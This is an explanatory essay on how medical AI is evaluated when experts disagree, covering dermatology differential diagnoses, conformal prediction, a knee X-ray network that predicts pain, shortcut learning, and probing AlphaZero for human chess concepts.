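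Pathologists are still better placed to judge whether the areas a model's map marks as cribriform glands really contain them. But they can't settle whether the tissue around the glands should raise a patient's predicted risk, because the Gleason system has no category for that tissue. Grisi and colleagues examined it only in patients from the hospital that supplied most of their training data. Testing whether it should raise predicted risk would require outcomes from patients at other hospitals.

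## Skin conditions: when the picture does not settle the diagnosis

Researchers can check a prostate cancer grade against what later happened to the patient. They have no comparable test for most skin conditions, because doctors rarely take a biopsy of a rash. A dermatologist working from photographs also can't feel the skin or ask the patient more questions. Dermatologists who label photographs for AI research therefore often give a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain what they see. Researchers then have to combine several dermatologists' lists into one standard for the model.

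### Why dermatologists give a list

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases*, explain how a list of possible diagnoses guides treatment. If the list contains eczema and psoriasis, a doctor can prescribe a steroid cream without deciding between them. If it contains eczema and tinea (a fungal infection), the same cream could make the patient worse, so the doctor might test for fungus first or try an antifungal cream, which is unlikely to aggravate eczema. Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, can justify a biopsy even when the doctor thinks another diagnosis is more likely.

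The team built a model for a service that lets clinics send photographs and medical histories to dermatologists. Three dermatologists reviewed each of 3,756 test cases and listed up to three diagnoses, and the team merged their lists into one for each case. The model's first answer matched the top diagnosis on the merged list in 71% of cases, and one of its first three answers did so in 93%. On a subset of 963 cases, the model's first answer was right 67% of the time, compared with 63% for dermatologists from outside the panel.

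Some answers counted as wrong were reasonable. When patients had dark marks left by inflammation, clinicians often named the condition that had caused the marks. Others wrote "contact dermatitis" where the panel had written "allergic contact dermatitis", and got no credit.

In *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye and colleagues, 2024), three dermatologists gave three different diagnoses in 40.7% of cases from one clinical collection. On those cases, a model included the reference diagnosis in its first three answers 63% of the time, and a comparison dermatologist did so 62% of the time. When the panel was unanimous, the dermatologist did better than the model, at 92% to 82%. The chest X-ray models described earlier also seemed closest to the experts on contested cases. In a second dermatology collection, though, the dermatologist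 did better than the model at every level of agreement.

### Merging the lists

The usual way to merge lists is inverse rank normalisation. A condition gets 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place and 1/3 for each third. Conditions that tie for a place split its points equally. Each condition's share is its points divided by the total.

Suppose three dermatologists look at a photograph of a red, scaly patch.

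| Dermatologist | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | eczema | tinea |
| B | eczema | psoriasis |
| C | tinea | none |

Eczema gets 1 + 1 = 2 points, tinea gets 1/2 + 1 = 1.5, and psoriasis gets 0.5. Their shares are 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. Researchers then typically keep only the top condition as the reference standard, so a model that answers "tinea" is marked wrong, even though tinea is on two of the three lists and is the only condition dermatologist C listed.

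Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, describe a real case in which much more depends on how the experts' answers are merged. Six dermatologists looked at photographs of a growth and gave these lists. Haemangiomas, pyogenic granulomas and angiokeratomas are all harmless growths of blood vessels.

| Dermatologist | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
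|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pyogenic granuloma | haemangioma | melanoma |
| 2 | angiokeratoma | atypical mole | none |
| 3 | haemangioma | ordinary mole, melanoma, bruising (tied) | none |
| 4 | haemangioma, melanoma, skin tag (tied) | none | none |
| 5 | melanoma | none | none |
| 6 | haemangioma | melanoma | ordinary mole |

Melanoma is on five of the lists and haemangioma on four, but inverse rank normalisation gives haemangioma 33% and melanoma 27%. The reference diagnosis is therefore haemangioma, a harmless growth.

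This result depends on how the dermatologists' points are combined. Dermatologist 5, who considered only melanoma, contributes 1 point in total, while dermatologist 6 contributes 1.83 by naming three conditions. If each dermatologist's points were scaled to add up to 1 before merging, melanoma would come first, with 32% to haemangioma's 30%, and the reference diagnosis would change from a harmless growth to a cancer.

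### Scoring a model against several possible answers

Stutz and colleagues propose keeping this doubt in the model's score, and they divide it into two kinds. Annotation uncertainty comes from the people labelling the photographs, and more annotators or better training can reduce it. Inherent uncertainty arises when a photograph doesn't settle the diagnosis, so more opinions about the same photograph won't remove it.

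Their method treats the merged shares as an estimate that could have come out differently. It draws many alternative sets of shares, λ, from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over shares that add up to 1:

λ ~ Dirichlet(γ × merged shares)

The number γ measures how much the evaluator trusts the dermatologists, and works roughly like a number of annotators. The larger γ is, the closer the alternatives stay to the merged shares. The certainty of a diagnosis is the proportion of alternatives in which it has the largest share.

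For the red, scaly patch, the results are as follows.

| Condition | Merged share | Certainty if γ = 8 | Certainty if γ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 50% | 64% | 80% |
| Tinea | 37.5% | 33% | 20% |
| Psoriasis | 12.5% | 3% | under 0.1% |

A model's uncertainty-adjusted accuracy on a case is the total certainty of the diagnoses it gives, and its overall score is the average across cases. Suppose one model answers "eczema or psoriasis" and another answers "eczema or tinea". Ordinary scoring marks both as right because both include eczema. With γ at 8, the first scores 67% and the second 97%. The second answer is also more useful to a doctor, because the possibility of tinea is a reason not to prescribe a steroid cream straight away.

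The difference was even larger in the real case. Two models each gave three diagnoses that included haemangioma, so both would pass against the single merged answer. The one that also included melanoma scored 99%, while the other scored 52%.

Stutz and colleagues also generated the shares with the Plackett–Luce model. It assumes that a dermatologist picks a first diagnosis with a probability equal to its share, then picks the next from those that remain, and so on. Unlike inverse rank normalisation, it explicitly models how a dermatologist produces a list. With this method, the two models scored 100% and 70%.

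### How much the scores change

The team applied both methods to four classifiers and 1,939 test cases, with 419 possible conditions. In at least a quarter of the cases, there was substantial doubt about which diagnosis should rank first. Ordinary scoring usually overstated how well the classifiers did, and did so more when the team assumed less trust in the dermatologists. With a medium level of trust, accuracy for a classifier's first three answers could differ by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable draws. A lead of one or two points over another model could therefore be due to chance variation in the panel's lists.

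The classifiers did much worse on a stricter test, which required their top two or three diagnoses to match the dermatologists'. They also ranked differently relative to each other. They had learned to find the leading diagnosis but were poor at identifying the alternatives, which a doctor also needs when using the list to plan treatment.

Grouping the conditions into low, medium and high risk removed only some of the doubt. Many cases still had evidence for more than one risk level, so a model's reported accuracy on high-risk cases can depend on how a study merges the lists. The haemangioma case would count as high-risk under one way of merging them and low-risk under another.

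Stutz and colleagues discussed some of the least certain cases with two dermatologists to find out why the annotators disagreed. They attributed most of the disagreements to missing information or inconclusive photographs, and only a few to mistakes. The exercise was informal, but it suggests that hiring more annotators would often not help. The method itself can't separate ambiguity from error, because an ambiguous photograph and carelessness by half the panel can produce the same even split.

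The adjusted score has two other weaknesses. First, the data don't determine γ, so Stutz and colleagues report results over a range of values, and anyone who wants a single number has to choose a value for γ. Second, the version based on inverse ranks doesn't protect against errors that the dermatologists share. It always gives a condition that nobody listed a share of zero, so if all three dermatologists name the same wrong condition and nothing else, the certainty of that condition is 100% whatever the value of γ.

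Keeping annotators' uncertainty in the labels also changes results when the question is yes or no. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) score models by counting an image that six of ten experts call positive as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one. They tested this on chest X-rays and on students' ratings of the asymmetry, border and colour of skin lesions. Scores generally fell, and on several tasks a different model ranked first. When the team repeatedly resampled the annotations, the new scores ranked the models more consistently than the ordinary ones.

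Lionetti and colleagues urge researchers to publish each expert's answers separately, or at least the share of experts who chose each label. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compares models with individual dermatologists, which requires separate answers. However, the public collection it used combines three dermatologists' diagnoses in one list without recording who gave which. The study began with 318 cases that all three had considered gradable, but its comparison covers only 78 of them. Those 78 had more diagnoses per case than the rest, and the dermatologists had been less confident about them.

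### Prediction sets and confidence

A model can express its own doubt by returning a set of diagnoses. Conformal prediction is a method for deciding how large the set should be. The user chooses an error rate, α, and collects *n* labelled cases that the model has not trained on. For each of them, the user notes the probability the model gave to the correct label. The threshold τ is roughly the value that a share α of these probabilities fall below. With 99 cases and an α of 0.28, it is the 28th lowest. For a new case *x*, the set contains every condition *k* to which the model gives at least that probability:

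*C*(*x*) = {*k* : π_*k*(*x*) ≥ τ}

If the new case comes from the same population as the others, the set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α, which is 72% in this example. The guarantee holds no matter how poor the model is, because the sets are larger when the model is worse.

But the guarantee applies only to the kind of label used to set the threshold. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, tested this on the dermatology data. When they set the threshold using a single merged label for each case, aiming for 72% coverage, the sets' coverage of the range of diagnoses the dermatologists had given fell about 10% short of that target.

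To see why, consider an extreme example in which every case is like the red, scaly patch and the model's probabilities equal the merged shares. The single label is always the leading condition, to which the model gives 50%, so the threshold is 50% and every set contains only that condition. Each set covers the single label but only half of the dermatologists' opinion.

Monte Carlo conformal prediction fixes this by drawing labels at random according to the shares. Ten draws for the scaly patch might give eczema five times, tinea four times and psoriasis once. With many draws, the threshold in the example drops to 37.5%, and the sets contain both eczema and tinea, which together account for 87.5% of the opinion. The method closed the gap on the real data.

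With one draw per case, the method guarantees coverage of 1 − α. Several draws give steadier results, but they reuse the same photograph, which violates an assumption behind the proof. Stutz and colleagues could then guarantee only 1 − 2α, or 44% coverage for a target of 72%, although the coverage they observed stayed close to the target. Setting aside some of the labelled cases for an extra correction brings the guarantee nearly back to 1 − α. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes a different statistical approach to the same problem.

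*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* finds that when errors make the labels more varied, the sets tend to be larger than necessary, which is safer than being too small. Merging the lists into one label tends to make the sets too small, because it removes variation that the lists contained.

Calibrating a model against majority labels can also make it overconfident when experts disagree. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Suppose dermatologists split two to one on every case and the model always gives the majority's answer. Every answer counts as right, so calibration pushes the model's confidence towards 100%, although a third of the dermatologists disagree. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that a common calibration method has this bias under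 simplifying assumptions, and that the error grows as the annotators become more divided. The standard check for calibration uses the same majority labels, so the model can still appear well calibrated.

Even a set of diagnoses that covers every dermatologist's opinion may leave out the disease the patient has. Stutz and colleagues say that a guarantee about expert opinion is the best possible when nobody observes the true diagnosis. Caprio, Stutz and colleagues later developed prediction regions meant to separate the sources of uncertainty, in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2025).

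### Images that both networks and dermatologists get wrong

Biopsies are more common for suspected skin cancers, so researchers can check whether models and dermatologists fail on the same cases. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained 25 networks to sort close-up images of skin lesions into eight types, including melanoma, ordinary moles and basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. They used five network designs and trained each on five different portions of the data. All 25 networks misclassified the same 823 images. The team calculated that if each network's errors had fallen on images at random, all 25 would have misclassified only zero to three of the same images.

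This rules out only the idea that every image is equally hard. The networks were trained on the same collection, so they could have learned the same errors. To see whether the images themselves were difficult, the team showed 190 of them to six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience. The dermatologists also saw 80 control images that every network had classified correctly.

| | Difficult images | Control images |
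|---|---|---|
| Images with a majority diagnosis | 152 | 74 |
| Majority diagnosis matched the reference | 45 (29.6%) | 49 (66.2%) |
| Cohen's kappa with the reference | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Fleiss's kappa among the dermatologists | 0.275 | 0.456 |

On the difficult images, the dermatologists did barely better than chance. They recognised none of the 14 basal cell carcinomas and 53% of the melanomas, compared with 90% of the melanomas among the controls.

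Wrong reference labels could produce the same pattern, since networks and dermatologists would both seem to fail whenever the label was wrong. Cino and colleagues could trace the labels of 254 difficult images, and biopsies had confirmed 245 of them. This makes widespread labelling errors unlikely, though biopsies can also be wrong. Lionetti and colleagues cite a Spanish study of 60 melanoma cases in which agreement between pathologists had a kappa of only about 0.5.

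These results suggest that having a dermatologist look at the same image is a poor way to catch a model's errors. If the dermatologists' majority diagnosis replaced the networks' answer on every one of these images, it would correct 30% of the networks' errors but replace 34% of their right answers with wrong ones. Since a reasonably good model is right far more often than it is wrong, the replacement would add more errors than it fixed.

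The comparison exaggerates the problem in some ways. The team chose only images that every network got wrong or every network got right, and tried to include every type of lesion, so rare types are more common than in a clinic. Dermatologists who see patients in person can also feel the lesion and ask about its history. And a dermatologist can be useful without knowing the right answer, because if the dermatologist and the network give different wrong answers, the disagreement can still prompt a biopsy. The danger is greatest when they give the same wrong answer. The published tables don't show how often that happened, because they compare the dermatologists only with the reference.

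Disagreement among the dermatologists could also serve as a warning of network error, since they agreed less on the images that the networks got wrong. But even on the control images, their kappa was only 0.456, so a rule that called for a biopsy whenever they disagreed would include many lesions that the networks had classified correctly.

Newer models might fail on different images. In a *JAMA Dermatology* study reported by McNulty (2026), an early network of the kind Cino and colleagues used classified 56.7% of lesions correctly. A newer model, PanDerm, classified 72.2% correctly, and dermatologists with more than ten years' experience classified 74.2% correctly. Some of the 823 images may have been hard only for the older networks, although the dermatologists' results suggest that many were hard for everyone.

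### How far poor images explain the errors

In their abstract, Cino and colleagues call image quality a primary driver of the failures, but in their conclusion they say it explains them only partly. The conclusion fits the evidence better. The dermatologists flagged 18 of the 270 images as blurred or otherwise poor. Even if all 18 were among the difficult images, they would be less than a tenth of that group. The team also appears to have left flagged images out of the analysis, and if so, those images can't explain the low accuracy on the rest. Milder blurring that nobody flagged could still have contributed.

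The team tried to detect poor images automatically by measuring how sharply brightness changes across each picture. One setting caught 83% of the images that the dermatologists had flagged, but also rejected 37% of the good ones. The team also searched the 50 blurriest images in the collection and found another 18 of low quality. Such a filter could prompt a clinic to take another photograph, which is easy to do, but it would not help with a sharp image of a melanoma that looks like a harmless mole.

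### What changes a classifier's verdict

A network and a dermatologist can also agree on a diagnosis for different reasons. *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined five classifiers that separate melanomas from lesions that resemble them. For each image, a generative model produced a similar one that was classified differently, and dermatologists described what had changed. Unlike TCAV, this approach doesn't require anyone to choose the concepts in advance.

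Some of the changes matched what dermatologists look for, such as the pattern of pigment within the lesion. Others did not, because the classifiers also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

Colour balance is the clearest shortcut, because it depends on the camera and the lighting. To test whether a model relies on it, researchers need only photograph the same lesion under different lights and see whether the model changes its diagnosis. Skin texture is harder to judge, because years of sun exposure can both change it and raise the risk of skin cancer. One dermatologist might reasonably call it useful evidence where another calls it a distraction. Asking more dermatologists would not settle which is right, so researchers could compare patients with similar-looking lesions but different surrounding skin, and use biopsy results to check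 whether texture helps to predict melanoma.

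## Knee X-rays: a model that predicts pain better than the radiologists' scale

Researchers can check a model of knee arthritis against patients' reports of pain as well as radiologists' opinions, whereas for many skin conditions they have only dermatologists' opinions. Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict patients' reported pain from knee X-rays, and it did so better than radiologists' grades of the same X-rays. Nobody knows which features of the X-ray the network uses, so the result could reflect a discovery about knees or a shortcut.

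### The Kellgren-Lawrence grade

In osteoarthritis, a joint's cartilage breaks down and the bone around it changes. The disease affects over 250 million people, and the knee accounts for 83% of the burden, according to *Classifications in Brief* (Kohn, Sassoon and Fernando, 2016). Doctors usually grade the disease's severity on a scale that Kellgren and Lawrence introduced in *Radiological Assessment of Osteo-Arthrosis* (1957).

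| Grade | Signs on the X-ray |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1 | tiny bone spurs of doubtful importance |
| 2 | definite bone spurs, normal space between the bones |
| 3 | definite bone spurs, moderately narrowed space, possible deformity |
| 4 | large bone spurs, severely narrowed space, hardened bone, definite deformity |

The scale grew out of research on rheumatism among coal miners in north-west England, according to the review *Omega-3 Supplementation and Its Effects on Osteoarthritis*. Two observers tested it on 510 X-rays of eight joints, from 85 people aged 55 to 64. Their grades for the knee had a correlation of 0.83. That is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because the correlation would be perfect even if one observer always graded a step higher than the other.

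*A proposed modification to the Kellgren and Lawrence classification for knee osteoarthritis* (2024) notes that later studies of the scale's reliability conflict. In *Radiographic Knee Osteoarthritis Is a Risk Factor for the Development of Dementia* (2024), two orthopaedic surgeons reached a kappa of 0.65, which would count as very good in the psychiatric trials. Some of the variation may come from differing definitions. Schiphof, de Klerk and colleagues report that researchers have been using five different versions of the criteria (*Impact of different descriptions of the Kellgren and Lawrence classification criteria*, 2011).

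The middle grades are the hardest to assign. Olsson, Akbarian and colleagues (2021), in *Automating classification of osteoarthritis according to Kellgren-Lawrence in the knee*, trained a network to grade X-rays and tested it against the consensus of two surgeons. Its AUC was 0.97 for grade 0 but only 0.80 for grade 2. Olsson and colleagues blame vague definitions, and add that the disease progresses without clear boundaries between grades.

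Even a perfectly reliable grade would predict pain poorly. *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023) compared grades with a questionnaire score that runs from 0 (extreme pain) to 100 (none). Among 3,668 X-rays with grade 0, 710 were of knees painful enough to count as symptomatic, and among 327 with grade 4, 88 were of knees that were not.

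### Training a network on pain

Pierson and colleagues used X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US project that followed 4,796 people aged 45 to 79 who had knee arthritis or a high risk of it. They included 4,172 of these people, with up to five visits each, for a total of 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit. They used 2,877 patients to train and tune the network and kept the other 1,295 for the final test. They split the data by patient so that the network could not do well on the test by recognising a knee from its training data.

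The network received an X-ray of both knees and predicted the pain score for one of them. During training it also had to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade and 18 other features that radiologists assess. If *Y* is the reported pain score, *C*ⱼ is the radiologists' value for feature *j*, and a hat marks the network's prediction, the training minimised

(*Y* − *Ŷ*)² + λ Σⱼ (*C*ⱼ − *Ĉ*ⱼ)²

The weight λ sets how much the radiologists' features count, and the team chose the value that gave the best pain predictions. Expert concepts therefore helped shape the network, but unlike a concept bottleneck model, the network could also use anything else in the image that predicted pain.

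On the test patients, the network's score explained 16% of the variation in pain (*R*²), compared with 10% for the grade. Both figures are low. The network's advantage remained when the team sorted its scores into five groups of the same sizes as the five grades, so the advantage did not come from a finer scale. Only 49% of knees fell in the group that matched their grade.

### The racial gap in pain

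Black patients in the test group reported much more pain than the others, nearly all of whom were white. The average difference was 10.6 points. Black patients also had somewhat higher grades, but earlier research had found that grades explained little of the difference in pain. Many researchers therefore looked for causes outside the knee, such as stress.

Pierson and colleagues asked how much of the gap remains between patients whose knees look equally bad. They fitted the equation

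pain score = *a* + *b* × group + *c* × severity

where *b* is the gap between two groups at the same severity. They measured severity first by the grade and then by the network's score. The percentages show how much of the original gap each measure accounts for.

| Groups compared | Original gap | Gap after adjusting for the grade | Gap after adjusting for the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 (9%) | 6.1 (43%) |
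| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 (16%) | 2.9 (32%) |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8%) | 3.7 (30%) |

The network accounts for 33% to 56% of the racial gap in pain (95% confidence interval), compared with 3% to 16% for the grade. Pierson and colleagues conclude that much of the extra pain comes from problems within the knee that the grade misses. One possible reason is that the scale was developed in white British populations.

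The choice of measure could affect treatment, because patients with higher grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that offers surgery to patients with severe pain and severe arthritis. When they used the network's score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%, although the total number of knees counted as severely arthritic stayed the same. They could not observe whether surgery would have helped those patients.

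### Why disagreement counts in the model's favour

The network matched the radiologists' grade on 49% of knees, which would be a poor result if the grade were the reference standard. Patients' reports of pain provide an independent way to compare the two, and the network predicts them better than the grade does. When Pierson and colleagues used both measures to predict pain, the grade added nothing detectable to the network's score. The score also predicted pain just as strongly after they adjusted for all 19 of the radiologists' features. A bottleneck model limited to those features would have missed whatever else in the X-rays the network used to predict pain.

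That last comparison used incomplete data. Radiologists in the project recorded most of the features only for people who developed arthritis in at least one knee during the study, and Pierson and colleagues entered zeros for everyone else. Some of the network's extra information could therefore come from ordinary bone spurs that nobody had recorded.

The network predicted pain better than the radiologists' scale, but this doesn't show that it outperforms radiologists, because they weren't asked to estimate pain. A grade can describe the bone correctly even when the knee doesn't hurt. Pain scores are also noisy. Hill and colleagues report that, at these patients' ages, a change in one person's score has to be at least 20 points to be distinguishable from measurement error. Averages over many patients are much more precise, so the scores can show which measure predicts pain better overall,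 but not which is more accurate for a particular knee.

Pierson and colleagues say they could not determine which features the network uses. An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI still presents the study as a definitive answer to whether the extra pain comes from the knee. That conclusion holds only if the network's information comes from the joint itself, and a second study of the same X-rays gives reason to doubt that it does.

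### Beer and refried beans

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on the project's X-rays to predict whether people avoided beer or refried beans. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an article from the researchers' own institution, Dartmouth Health, describes the predictions as surprisingly accurate. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that the researchers used more than 25,000 X-rays and ruled out chance as the explanation for the results.

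*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) argues that the task should have been impossible for a model with any real understanding. But a person who could tell where each X-ray was taken might also do better than chance, because diets vary from place to place. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024), Koback, Hill and colleagues trained a network to identify which clinic had produced each of the project's X-rays, and it was right more than 95% of the time. Patients' characteristics and outcomes also differed significantly between the clinics.

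Those two facts are enough to give a network a shortcut for predicting pain. Suppose half the patients attend a clinic where the average pain score is 80, and the other half attend one where it is 90. If scores vary as much as they do in this project (a standard deviation of 16.2 points), a network that has learned nothing about knees, but recognises the clinic and always predicts its average, will have an *R*² of about 0.095. That is nearly as high as the Kellgren-Lawrence grade's 0.10.

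Models can also pick up traces that X-ray machines and patients leave in the images. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) cites studies in which the identity of the scanner predicted hip fractures, and others in which demographic traits could be recovered from the internal activity of radiology models. The Dartmouth networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Dartmouth Health reports that the team's attempts to remove such cues were only marginally successful, and that the networks learned others instead.

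The pain result may still be correct. A damaged knee can hurt, and even the standard grade predicts pain to some extent, whereas no plausible mechanism connects beans to the shape of a knee. But the bean study shows that accurate prediction is not sufficient evidence of a new sign of disease. Hill told Dartmouth Health that for discoveries of this kind "the burden of proof just goes way up".

### How far the controls go

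Pierson and colleagues anticipated several shortcuts. Their strongest check was to train the network on four of the project's five sites and test it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. The network had no training data from the test site, so identifying the site couldn't help it. It still predicted pain better than the grade at all five. Its average *R*² was 0.13, against 0.10 for the grade, and it accounted for 31% of the racial gap, against 7%. Recognising individual sites therefore can't explain most of the result.

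Cues that work at every clinic, such as signs of body weight, could still help the network predict pain. The team found that the network also predicted pain better than the grade did among patients of similar weight. They then adjusted for site, visit, age, sex, weight, previous injuries, smoking and other traits together. A one-point difference in the network's prediction went with a difference in reported pain of 0.94 points before the adjustment and 0.77 points after it. Most of the association remained, but such an adjustment can only account for measured traits.

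Race is harder to rule out. If the network had detected only patients' race, adjusting for its score would not have reduced the racial gap, because the equation already includes race. It would be a bigger problem if the network had detected both race and real differences in the knees. Suppose Black patients' knees are worse, which lowers their pain scores by 2 points, and the network also detects that these patients are Black and lowers its predictions by another 3. Among patients of the same race, the network's scores would still differ only because their knees differ, so the scores would still predict pain after an adjustment for race. But the network would appear to account for 5 points of the gap when the knees account for 2.

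Pierson and colleagues found that the score still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education, but the score in this example would pass the same test.

In a more informative experiment, the team trained a network on data with no Black patients, and it accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse data averaged 4.9 times as much. The team's explanation is that diverse data let the networks learn features that matter in Black patients' knees. But those networks could also have accounted for more of the gap by partly learning to recognise Black patients and associate them with pain, which a network trained without Black patients can't do. The first network's share, about a fifth of the gap, is therefore a safer estimate than 43% of how much the knees explain, though traces of weight or income could contribute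 even to that share.

The network's score also predicted who would be in severe pain at later visits, even among patients who started with equal pain. This suggests the score isn't picking up random fluctuations in the questionnaire. But a patient's race, income and clinic mostly stay the same between visits, so a shortcut based on them could also predict later pain.

Hill and colleagues, from the same Dartmouth group, had tried to predict pain in 2023, before the bean study. They cropped each image to a 14-centimetre square around the joint, partly to remove marks specific to a site. Their network's *R*² was 0.14, so most of the predictive information does not depend on the edges of the picture. However, cropping does not remove differences in exposure or sharpness. The network flagged 404 (57%) of the 710 painful knees with grade 0, but at a similar cut-off for pain it flagged nearly half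 of all knees.

Hill and colleagues argued that a network's success at predicting pain sets a minimum for how much of the pain comes from inside the knee. The group's later work undermines this argument, because if part of the success comes from recognising clinics or patients, the true share could be lower than that minimum.

### Tests that could separate a discovery from a shortcut

The network needs a test on X-rays from hospitals outside the project, because the project's five sites followed a common protocol. Models often do much worse on outside data, as *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes for chest X-rays. Emory, a large US health system, has released knee X-rays with linked pain scores, and this dataset would suit the test.

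Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, used the Emory data to sort 20,030 patients into three groups by age, grade, pain and other illnesses. Black patients made up 54% of the group whose pain was out of proportion to the X-ray, but only 29% and 31% of the other two. This supports the finding that the grade leaves much of Black patients' pain unexplained. The analysis can't show whether the missing cause is in the knee, because the team did not train a network to predict pain from the images.

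Researchers could also compare patients who share a clinic, machine, race, age and weight but differ in pain. The closest match is between one person's two knees, which appear on the same X-ray but have separate pain scores. If the network correctly predicts which knee hurts more, the clinic and the patient's background can't explain its success. The project's existing data would allow this test. It would show how much of the network's information is about the knee, though it would not directly explain the racial gap.

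Researchers can test whether the network depends on particular cues by altering the images. *RoentMod* (2026) describes a program that adds signs of one disease to normal chest X-rays to check whether a model also raises its estimates for unrelated diseases. For knees, researchers could change the exposure or the surroundings and leave the joint untouched. If the predicted pain changed, the network would be using a shortcut.

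Pierson and colleagues used a simpler method. They covered one small region of the X-ray at a time and mapped which regions changed the model's prediction most. In their example, those regions were in and around the joint, but *Mask of Truth* (2025) warns that a model can focus on the right region and still use the wrong feature.

The most convincing evidence would be an anatomical cause that doctors themselves could look for. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying significant structural factors associated with knee pain severity*, searched for one in MRI scans of 567 people from the same project. In 421 knees, a radiologist examined the areas that a network had highlighted as related to pain, and most often found fluid or inflammation in the joint (31%) or cartilage loss (31%). But the radiologist had selected cases in which the highlighted area centred on a single lesion, so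 the counts can't show that the lesions caused the pain. The scans also predicted pain severity little better than the Kellgren-Lawrence grade did, with AUCs of about 0.70 and 0.68 respectively.

Pierson and colleagues found that, among the patients who had MRI scans, standard MRI findings accounted for only 2% of the racial gap in pain, while the network's score from an ordinary X-ray accounted for 52%. This makes the missing cause more puzzling because MRI shows cartilage and soft tissue in much more detail than an X-ray does. Either the X-rays contain a sign that the standard MRI checklist leaves out, or some of the network's information does not come from the joint.

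### Using a score that nobody can explain

In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, the philosophers Grote and Keeling (2022) object that Pierson and colleagues place the cause of the extra pain inside the knee without offering a causal explanation. They still defend using such a model, even if it is more accurate for Black patients than for white ones, an assumption they call speculative. In their view, fairness depends on the final decision a doctor makes with the model's help, so a biased score can be acceptable if the doctor corrects for it.

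Grote and Keeling admit that correcting a model is difficult when its workings are opaque and the doctor has little time. The knee network is hard to correct because a doctor who sees a high score next to a grade of 0 has no feature to check on the X-ray. The score could still be a reason to examine the knee again or order a scan, where a mistake would do little harm. Recommending surgery because of it would need stronger evidence, ideally that operations relieve pain in patients with high scores and low grades. Pierson and colleagues suggest showing doctors a heat map along with the score, but a heat map wouldn't show that the score is medically meaningful, since the networks that predicted who avoided refried beans produced heat maps too.

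## Chess: teaching grandmasters the concepts of a stronger program

Nobody yet knows whether the knee network found a new sign of disease or a shortcut. Such questions are easier to settle in chess, where the best programs beat every human player and game results can be used to check both the programs and the players. Researchers have used AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, to test whether a self-taught program has human concepts and whether people can learn the concepts that only the program has.

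AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search explores sequences of moves and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. The network learned entirely from games the program played against itself, so no expert's labels shaped its concepts.

### Human concepts in a self-taught network

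McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether AlphaZero's activations contain information about human concepts. They took some concepts from the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. These included king safety, threats and material (the value of each side's remaining pieces). They also wrote 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player has a pawn pinned to the king.

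Each concept is a formula, so two people who apply it to the same position get the same value, but someone still has to choose the formula. An earlier version of the paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), points out that other programs would give different values and that no grandmaster evaluates positions exactly as Stockfish does.

For each concept *c*, the team trained a linear probe on the activations *z* at one layer of the network:

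*g*(*z*) = *w* · *z* + *b*

The team fitted the weights *w* to make (*g*(*z*) − *c*)² small, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. They repeated this for all 20 layers and at many points in the network's training. For comparison, they also ran the probes on the raw position, an untrained network and random labels.

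The table combines the probe results with an analysis of how well human concepts predict the network's evaluation of a position and an analysis of the network's preferred opening moves. Training lasted a million steps.

| Training steps | Change in the network |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space begin to predict its evaluations |
| 10,000–30,000 | It learns most of the importance of material |
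| about 32,000 | Probes for many concepts improve rapidly; king safety, threats and mobility start to matter much more |
| 25,000–60,000 | It adopts standard opening moves |
| 128,000 | Its relative values for the pieces approach the conventional ones |

Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, also compared versions of the program by studying their games. He thought the version at 16,000 steps had a crude grasp of material, the version at 32,000 had a solid one, and later versions improved mainly in king safety. His account broadly matches the order in the table, which is good evidence that the measurements reflect how the program plays.

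### What the human concepts leave out

From 64,000 training steps onward, a probe halfway through the network explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. The probes barely detected some other concepts, mostly about pawns. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the penalty on the probes' weights may partly explain this, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

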